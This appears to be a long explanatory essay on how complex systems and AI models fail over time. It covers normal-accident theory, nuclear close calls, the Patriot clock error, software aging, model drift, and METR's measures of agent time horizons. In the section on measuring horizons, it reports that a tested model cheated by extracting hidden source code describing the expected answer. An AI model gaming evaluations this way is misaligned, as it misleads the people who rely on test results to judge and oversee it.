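Cruise employees described the scenario with phrases such as "insane hypothetical", and few people would have predicted that exact sequence. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath the car. That rule would have covered this accident without anyone having to imagine it. It would also leave more cars stopped in the road, sometimes in the way of an ambulance, so designers would have to accept some harm of another kind.

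### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, even if the valve stayed open, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument's reading led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they misled the operators.

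In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents of this type are a consequence of two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop and think. He placed technologies on a grid according to these properties:

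| | Mostly simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow expected what he called normal accidents in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so there is little time to correct a mistake. A university is complex, but a mistake in the timetable seldom does serious harm because there is time to correct it. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail quickly, but its engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect each other.

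Perrow thought good management could not solve the problem because an organisation cannot fully meet the conflicting demands of complexity and tight coupling. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but improvising takes time, so a tightly coupled system needs people who immediately follow procedures set in advance.

Adding safeguards may not help either. A safety device is another part that can interact with the rest, and people who trust it may run the system faster or check it less carefully. Perrow's examples include the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where engineers had installed a piece of metal as a late addition to make a meltdown less dangerous. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he wanted to keep and improve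 chemical plants and air travel, where he judged the benefits greater or the alternatives worse.

The Cruise accident had both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. The map error was harmless until it coincided with a misread collision, and people had only a twentieth of a second to notice. But the designers could have loosened the coupling simply by making the car wait. Perrow's case for abandoning a technology is more persuasive when waiting is impossible or dangerous.

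### Organisations that seldom have accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They spent long periods on American aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers. On a carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands jets in quick succession on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Yet serious accidents were rare, and the researchers called such organisations high-reliability organisations.

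They attributed the record to constant training, overlapping checks and an unusual approach to rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing that looked unsafe. In quiet periods the crew followed the normal hierarchy, but when the pace increased, whoever knew most about the immediate problem made the decisions. If this description is right, an organisation can alternate between central control and improvisation, and Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought.

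Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, emphasised how these organisations treat small mistakes. In one story from the carriers, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they praised him in a ceremony instead of punishing him, which gave others a reason to admit their own mistakes.

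The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that less successful ones lacked the same habits. Their observations show that people can run hazardous equipment for years with few accidents, but do not establish the chance of a disaster that would be expected only once in several decades.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, and the military gave safety a high priority, so he expected the record to support the high-reliability school. He then searched archives for close calls and examined what had caused them and whether the organisations had learned from them.

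One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which signaled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. Someone drove onto the runway flashing a car's headlights and stopped them before they took off.

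In a second case, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Its tasks included watching the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communication line. This safeguard had created a new way to get a false warning. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar station and a bomb had exploded, the radar and its backup would both have gone silent, as they would in an attack.

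Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school. He also found that officials had strong reasons to play down close calls, which made it harder for the organisations to learn. But close calls can support either side. A defender of the high-reliability school can say that the driver at Volk Field shows why organisations need several chances to catch a mistake, while Perrow's supporters can say that only the driver stopped the pilots from taking off with nuclear weapons. Neither interpretation shows how often accidents happen. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organisations prevent every accident. It had studied how some of them keep accidents rare.

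### Vague terms and a confusion about safety

Perrow placed technologies on his grid by judgement and offered no scale for complexity or coupling. If an investigator calls a plant complex only after it has had a surprising accident, the theory can explain anything. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, made this criticism in 1999. He added that the theory covers few accidents, since Perrow attributed many famous ones to ordinary negligence. Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island did not fit the theory. A relief valve had stuck open at another American reactor in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

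Complexity can be measured, however. Frederick Wolf devised a measure of it for American oil refineries and reported in 2001 that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity makes accidents more likely. It is weaker support for the claim that accidents can't be prevented, because some refineries had fewer releases than others.

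*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both schools confuse reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, with safety, which means that nobody comes to harm. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 illustrates the difference. According to the most likely explanation, the lander's legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. On this account, more reliable parts would not have prevented the loss, because the sensors and the engine control each worked as specified and the combination of the two caused the failure.

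This criticism weakens the evidence from both sides. Leveson and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control partly to its design, which keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors with simple rules for passing an aircraft from one to the next. Because designers deliberately loosened the system's coupling, the controllers' success doesn't show that skilled people can make a tightly coupled system safe. But the example also counts against Perrow's pessimism, because it shows that designers can change coupling. Backup parts, which Perrow thought so likely to cause trouble, are only one way to make a system safer.

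### Normal accidents in AI

Matthijs Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. He argued that AI systems can be opaque even to their builders and act too fast for people to intervene, so accidents may result from how the systems work rather than from carelessness. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turned the theory into a practical guide, in which developers judge how tightly an AI system is coupled to its surroundings and how complex its interactions are, and take more precautions where both are high. Yampolskiy also co-wrote the prediction that every AI will eventually fail, but here he treats the risk as one that varies between uses and that people can reduce.

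Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) were less hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads, which would couple them tightly, and consider a normal accident only a matter of time. All three papers argue mainly by analogy with older technologies, which doesn't provide a failure rate for AI. The risk also depends heavily on a model's role. An X-ray classifier is loosely coupled to the patient's treatment if its results wait for a radiologist, but would be tightly coupled if its output started a drug pump.

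Financial markets have had something like the accident that Bianchi and colleagues describe. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts at a pace tied to the volume of trading. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. They began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The selling program had followed its instructions, and the pause loosened the coupling between the programs enough to break the cycle.

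Researchers have since begun to study groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps and act on the results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between failure to coordinate on a shared goal, conflict, and cooperation that people do not want. It warns that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each is safe alone. Testing agents one at a time would miss such dangers, just as testing single parts misses errors in how they fit together.

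*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. It examined records of language models working in teams on tasks such as programming, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification and design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The first two closely resemble what Lutz found among human engineers. Clearer roles and better coordination helped, but did not eliminate the failures. However, the failures were mostly wrong answers and unfinished programs, and the systems were early ones. The results show that teams of agents fail through their interactions, but not that they must eventually cause a disaster.

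### Certain for each system or expected across many?

Perrow wrote that the word "normal" in "normal accident" described a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. He did not mean that every nuclear power station will have a meltdown. He compared such accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. The comparison is unfortunate, because everyone dies but most power reactors have never had a meltdown. The record since 1984, with severe accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, fits the prediction that a large industry will have some disasters, but not that each plant will have one.

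The recall of Cruise's software shows how much these two predictions can differ. After reviewing past driving and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a car drove a hypothetical 300,000 miles in its life, it would have between a 0.3% and a 3% chance of such a collision. If each of the 950 cars drove a hypothetical 50,000 miles a year, the chance of at least one in the fleet would be between 38% and 99% in a single year.

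Cruise also wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Perrow's supporters would need evidence that new dangerous combinations keep appearing as fast as engineers remove old ones to show that accidents are certain in the long run despite such repairs. This is plausible for a system that people keep enlarging and connecting to others, but much less so for a simple one that they leave alone. Neither Perrow's grid nor Sagan's close calls measures how fast new combinations appear compared with how fast engineers remove them. Koopman calls another major accident involving a self-driving vehicle "inevitable", but he is referring to a whole industry on public roads, and he adds that such an accident need not be a reason to stop developing the technology.

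## Why does unchanged software, or an unchanged model, get worse with time?

An unchanged system gains no new faults, but it can still fail more often over time. A running program may accumulate small errors or use up its computer's memory, which engineers call software aging and usually fix with a restart. A trained model may become less accurate because the world no longer matches the data it learned from, which is called drift. Restarting the model doesn't fix drift because it doesn't change what the model has learned.

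Either process can make the hazard rise with time. If it keeps rising, the system will eventually fail, so it matters a great deal whether people can stop the rise.

### A clock that was a third of a second wrong

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby battery of Patriot missiles, meant to shoot down such missiles, never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

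The computer's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the program converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has infinitely many digits in binary, as one third has in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that the program cut one tenth off after 23 binary digits. Written as a fraction, one tenth is 838,860.8/8,388,608, and the program dropped the 0.8. This made every converted time too short by about one part in a million.

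After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second. Each came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short, which adds up to 0.34 seconds. The radar looked for a missile only in a limited area around its predicted position, and the error moved that area away from the missile:

| Hours since restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
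| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(These are GAO's figures. The shifts imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that the same report gives for a Scud, the last one would be about 575 metres.)

Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% of the search area after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time. It reaches 50% after about 20 hours, when the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

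Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is too little to matter. He learned that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they modified the software for the Gulf War, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. As a result, the program subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled, and the fault became more dangerous the longer the system ran.

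The Patriot's operating conditions had also changed. Its designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the army left batteries running in fixed positions. Officials received the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack and released corrected software on 16 February, but they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They did not calculate when the system would lose its target. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

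An accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers, because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the case shows how a program can get worse while its code stays the same. The Patriot's internal state included a number that grew every hour until the system was restarted.

### A counter that overflows after 248 days

The Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, which manage the electricity from the generators on its engines. In the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a counter in each unit's software overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If a crew had switched on all four units at the same time, all four would enter this mode together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight, which the FAA thought could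 lead to loss of control.

The FAA does not say how the counter works, but it may be a signed 32-bit number, a common way of storing whole numbers, that advances every hundredth of a second. Such a number can go no higher than 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the counter would reach after 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days. The next step would turn the largest positive number into the most negative one. This explanation is an inference from the close match between that figure and the 248 days.

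Having four units gave no protection against this fault, because they ran the same software and could reach the limit at the same moment. If mechanics switch each aircraft off every month, none gets near 248 days, so a fleet could fly for millions of hours without revealing the fault. Boeing found it in laboratory testing.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power completely at least every 120 days, which took about an hour of work each time. These restarts prevent the failure because the counter never gets halfway to its limit, but they depend on somebody remembering to do them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the repeated power-offs with a requirement to install new software.

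AI hardware can have similar limits. Google Cloud's *Known issues* page describes two firmware problems that can interrupt work on Nvidia B200 chips, which run AI models. It lists more than 65 days of continuous running as one sign of trouble and recommends resetting the chips at least every 60 days.

### Memory leaks around language models

A program leaks memory when it keeps claiming memory without releasing all of it afterwards. This can eventually slow the computer or crash the program. Researchers have found signs of aging in systems including web servers, object-detection programs and a blockchain platform, according to *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026).

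Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for memory leaks in the software that runs language models. They set up one model on several kinds of server and sent each a stream of requests, in six runs of 36 hours each. The servers' private memory grew in every run, by about 2, 31 and 157 kilobytes an hour in the three main configurations. These configurations shared the same basic path for running the model, so Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the leaks to the surrounding software. The leak also appeared when they sent a server few requests, so heavy load was not the cause.

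Users would hardly have noticed any change, since response times and error rates stayed flat in nearly every run and the largest slowdown was about 2% over the 36 hours. Even at 157 kilobytes an hour, a server would need about nine months to leak one gigabyte. Cotroneo and Cukic point out that 36 hours may be too short to reveal slower effects and that their test did not imitate the bursts of real traffic. The servers aged in the sense that a measurable quantity got worse, but the decline did not amount to failure within 36 hours, and this test does not show whether it would after a year.

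Language models also write software that ages. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) describes long tests of four applications generated by language models. Memory use grew in all four, and several became slower. An image-processing program declined faster than the simpler ones. Programs written by people also leak memory, so these results alone don't show that the generated programs were worse.

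### When does a restart help?

In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed restarting programs on a schedule instead of waiting for them to fail. They described trying this on a system that collected telephone billing data. The operator shuts the program down in an orderly way, ideally when few people are using it, and starts it again in a clean state. A long scientific calculation can resume from a saved checkpoint. A restart clears the errors a fault has caused but leaves the fault in the program.

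This helps only if the hazard rises while the program runs. Suppose the total hazard t days after a restart is (t/100)^k, the Weibull curve again, and an operator wants the program to get through 300 days without a failure:

| Hazard while the program runs | Survival with no restart | With a restart every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.01% | 41% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 18% | 0.4% |

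If a program becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs, restarting it helps because each restart returns it to its safest period. If the chance of failure stays constant, restarts make no difference. If the program becomes less likely to fail as it runs, for example because it mostly crashes while starting up, restarts do harm by returning it to its most dangerous period.

Restarts also cost something, since the program is unavailable in the meantime. Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, calculate the schedule with the lowest average cost. A simplified version of their calculation divides the expected cost of one cycle, from one start to the next, by the cycle's average length. If a failure costs 100 times as much as a restart, and the hazard rises as in the first row of the table, the cost per day is:

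- 1.13 with no scheduled restarts;
- 0.33 with a restart every 30 days;
- 0.20 with a restart every 10 days;
- 1.01 with a restart every day.

With the cost of a restart set at one unit, the best interval between restarts is about ten days. In the model that Dohi and colleagues analyse, a program moves from a sound state into a vulnerable one before it fails. If its failure rate doesn't rise while it is in the vulnerable state, the best policy is either to restart as soon as it enters that state or never to schedule a restart.

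Whether restarts can prevent failure indefinitely depends on the fault. The counter in the Boeing 787 causes no failure before day 248, so restarting every 120 days means it never causes one. In the example with the rising hazard, the total hazard still grows by 0.09 every 30 days, so the program will eventually fail, though much later than without restarts. A restart also helps only if it discards whatever has gone wrong. A program that has saved its errors to disk loads them again, and AI agents that keep notes from one task to the next can have the same problem.

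### Programs that fall behind

Some writers use "software aging" for a slower process that restarting cannot fix. Parnas's 1994 lecture *Software Aging* describes two causes. The first is that a program's owners do not update it as its users' needs change. Parnas says a program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second is that people change the program without understanding its original design. After many such changes, nobody understands the program, and each new correction is more likely to introduce a fault.

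Parnas distinguishes memory leaks from what he calls aging. He compares leaks to kidney failure and considers them easier to cure. He considers aging inevitable, because designers can prepare a program only for the changes they foresee. He also recalls cases from the early years of the software industry when each correction introduced more than one new error on average. If each correction removes one fault and adds 1.1, a program with 100 faults will have 110 after 100 corrections. Engineers in that position had to abandon the program or stop repairing it.

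His argument shows that a successful program will need changes and that some of these will go wrong, but not that the program will fail dangerously. Owners can also replace an old program before it causes harm, as happened with the train control software on Line 14 in Paris. But like his 1960 program, a trained model can stay exactly the same and still become less suited to its job.

### How drift makes a model less accurate

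A developer who trains a model on past data assumes that future cases will be similar. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiology departments, lists things that can make this assumption false, including new scanners, different patients and changes in how a hospital works. It distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how common each answer is, and in how the inputs relate to the answers. The following examples use invented figures for the pneumonia classifier.

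**The inputs change.** The classifier reads 200 X-rays a day, all from the hospital's old scanner, and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 0.2 a day. The hospital then buys a second scanner whose images look slightly different, and the classifier gets 2% of those wrong. If each scanner now produces 100 images a day, the classifier makes 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 errors a day, about ten times as many as before. It would have made the same errors on the second scanner's images on its first day.

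**The disease becomes more or less common.** Suppose the classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. In summer, 20 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags 18 of them and 49 patients without it, so 27% of its warnings are right. In a winter epidemic, 200 of every 1,000 have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 180 of them and 40 patients without it. This makes 82% of its warnings right, but it misses 20 cases instead of 2.

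**The relation between inputs and answers changes.** Specialists call this concept drift. For example, out of 1,000 X-rays, 30 show a faint shadow that a hospital's doctors have always treated as pneumonia, and the classifier has learned to do the same. The doctors then conclude from new research that the shadow is harmless. The classifier now makes 30 new errors per 1,000 images, but checking the images alone would not reveal the problem because they look the same as before.

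### An experiment with 128 models and datasets

To find out how common such declines are, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deploying models at different dates. They collected 32 datasets covering several years: the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. Every model predicted reasonably well at first.

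In each simulation, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a later time. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the mean squared error had doubled and a typical error was about 41% larger. They ran 20,000 simulations, and models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

The declines took several forms. Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for a long time and then suddenly got much worse, although nothing in a plot of the data explained the timing. In some, the typical error stayed low while the worst predictions became much worse, so the average error would have shown little change. In others, the error rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

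The hospital records show how hard it can be to predict a decline. One model of patient traffic stayed about as accurate for several years, even though the data contained extreme values and drifted downwards. In another test on hospital data, the error rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even though the model was typically predicting a wait less than an hour ahead and the records had no obvious seasonal pattern.

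The type of model also mattered. On the same weather data, a neural network began to deteriorate after about a year, while a linear model remained accurate throughout. An unchanged model's average error depends only on the model and on the mix of inputs and correct answers it receives, so if the error rises, the mix must have changed. Vela and colleagues conclude that AI models "age" in a way that drift alone doesn't explain, which cannot be quite right for an unchanged model. Their results do show, however, that a change too subtle to notice in the data can ruin one model without harming another.

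The 91% figure applies to these 128 pairs and is weak evidence about AI in general. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and there is good reason to expect share prices to be unstable. All the models predicted numbers, and none read images or text. The paper also doesn't state how much error had to increase to count as a decline, so the 91% may include some declines too small to matter to a user. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out data with abrupt changes, which are the changes most likely to cause trouble. The stable pairs refute the claim that every unchanged model must get worse within a few years.

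A model may also have a job in which nothing relevant changes. The rules of checkers stay the same, and so does the meaning of the distances and speeds that collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft take as input. The mix of situations can still change, for example if the sky becomes more crowded. In hospitals, by contrast, equipment, patients and treatments all change within the life of a model.

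### When a model changes its own data

The radiology guide lists the growing use of AI among the changes that can make a model less accurate. Once people act on a model's answers, those answers affect the data that this model and later ones receive.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 40 of them but misses the other 10, who have an unusual form of the disease. If doctors do further tests only on flagged patients, the hospital's records will contain 40 confirmed cases, all found by the classifier, so it will appear to have missed nobody. If developers then train a new version on these records, the training data will include no confirmed cases of the unusual form, and the new version may do worse on such cases than the old one.

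Success can also mislead developers. Suppose a model warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. Of 100 patients it warns about, 60 would deteriorate without prompt treatment, but treatment prevents this in 40 of them. In the records, only 20 of the 100 warnings are followed by a deterioration. If a developer mistakes the other 80 for false alarms and retrains the model on them, it will learn that the early signs of danger are mostly harmless. The new version would give fewer warnings, and patients whom the old one protected would come to harm.

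A hospital can correct the first problem by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the classifier did not flag. With 10 missed cases per 1,000 patients, 200 patients a day and a 5% sample, they would find about one missed case every ten days. The second problem is harder, because nobody wants to withhold treatment from a random group of patients. Developers can record which patients received treatment and try to adjust for its effect, but this requires assumptions about what would have happened without it.

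### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring a model works best when the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. A weather forecaster knows by tomorrow whether today's prediction was right. In medicine, where the law requires monitoring for some devices, the correct answer may come months later, or never if the patient goes elsewhere.

Suppose the X-ray classifier's error rate triples overnight, from 0.2 to 0.6 errors a day, and the correct diagnosis for each X-ray arrives 90 days later. The hospital sees no sign of the change for the first 90 days. It then needs perhaps another month of diagnoses to be sure that the rise from about 6 errors a month to 18 isn't chance. By then the classifier has made about 72 errors instead of 24.

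Staff could instead watch the inputs, which they can see immediately. They would quickly notice a new scanner but miss the change in how doctors interpret a faint shadow. They would also get many false alarms, since some of the models Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate while their data drifted a great deal. A monitor that tracks only the average error misses models whose worst predictions get worse while the typical ones stay good. Vela and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the errors themselves as often as possible, and testing how a model ages on past data before choosing it.

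### What retraining restores and what it can break

If the world has changed and developers have correct answers for recent cases, they can retrain the model and often recover the lost accuracy. They have to decide how far back the new training data should go. Using only recent data may leave out a season or a rare disease, but older data may no longer reflect current conditions at a hospital.

Retraining can also introduce errors. In the most drastic case, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. Suppose an old version of the classifier misreads 30 of 10,000 X-rays and a new one misreads 20, but the old version read 12 of those 20 correctly. The new version is better on average, but it endangers those 12 patients. Radiologists who had learned where the old version tended to go wrong will also be checking for the wrong errors.

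When Vela and colleagues repeatedly trained a model of hospital waiting times, each time on three months of data, even the direction of some effects changed. Depending on the date, a patient's age or sex could lengthen the predicted wait, shorten it or make no difference. Retraining a model that treats men and women alike may therefore produce one that treats them differently. The researchers report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these, which leaves them with models that may be out of date.

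Developers can reduce the danger by running the new version alongside the old one for a time, examining the cases where the two disagree, and keeping the old version ready to restore. But collecting evidence about each version takes time. If an error is so dangerous that it must happen less than once in 100,000 images, then by the rule of three the hospital needs 300,000 X-rays without that error, which takes about four years. If it retrains the classifier every month to keep up with drift, it will have gone through nearly 50 versions by then.

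## Are AI agents more likely to fail the longer a task lasts?

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. A model that reads X-rays starts afresh with each image, but an agent works in steps that build on one another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, also changes as the work goes on. If the rate falls quickly, an agent that has got through the first hour will probably get through the next ten, but if it rises, early success is weak evidence of later success.

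### Errors that multiply

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − e)^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. This is the survival formula with steps in place of hours. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the argument against language models in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and LeCun treated each piece as a step.

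The argument assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs an error. If an agent errs in 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Its chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but ten times as slowly. How the errors are spread also matters. If ten tasks of 100 steps contain ten errors in total, again 1% of steps, but all ten occur in the same task, the other nine tasks succeed.

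Agents seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, looked at samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in half of its failures.

Even if both assumptions are true, the formula has a hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a given chance of success, s:

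H = ln(s)/ln(1 − e)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of H = 69 steps. If it gets 99.9% right, H rises to 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can handle. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files was a certain kind of program, took people a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing share-trading strategies run much faster, took about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks was the average time taken by those who succeeded. Agents then tried each task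 about eight times.

For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs to do the task, β determines how steeply the success rate declines as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

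A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this definition, the X-ray classifier never does a long task, however many years the hospital uses it.

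METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most estimates changed only modestly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

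Another METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR added longer tasks. He also reports second-hand, from the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

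Cheating makes the horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

These horizons are for a success rate of 50%, which is too low for a job where failure can kill. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. METR does not report horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

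### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the missing figures. He noticed that METR's results fitted a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, about as well as they fitted METR's own curve. An agent's time horizon would then be a half-life. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

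If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, its horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its horizon for 50%, and its horizon for 99% is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. He thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the rate was exactly constant or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

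In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. For every model the shape k was below 1, which means a falling hazard, and Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February. AI agents mostly had a shape of about 0.6, as Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, while the human professionals had 0.37. The following figures compare a constant hazard with a shape of 0.6 for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

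| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
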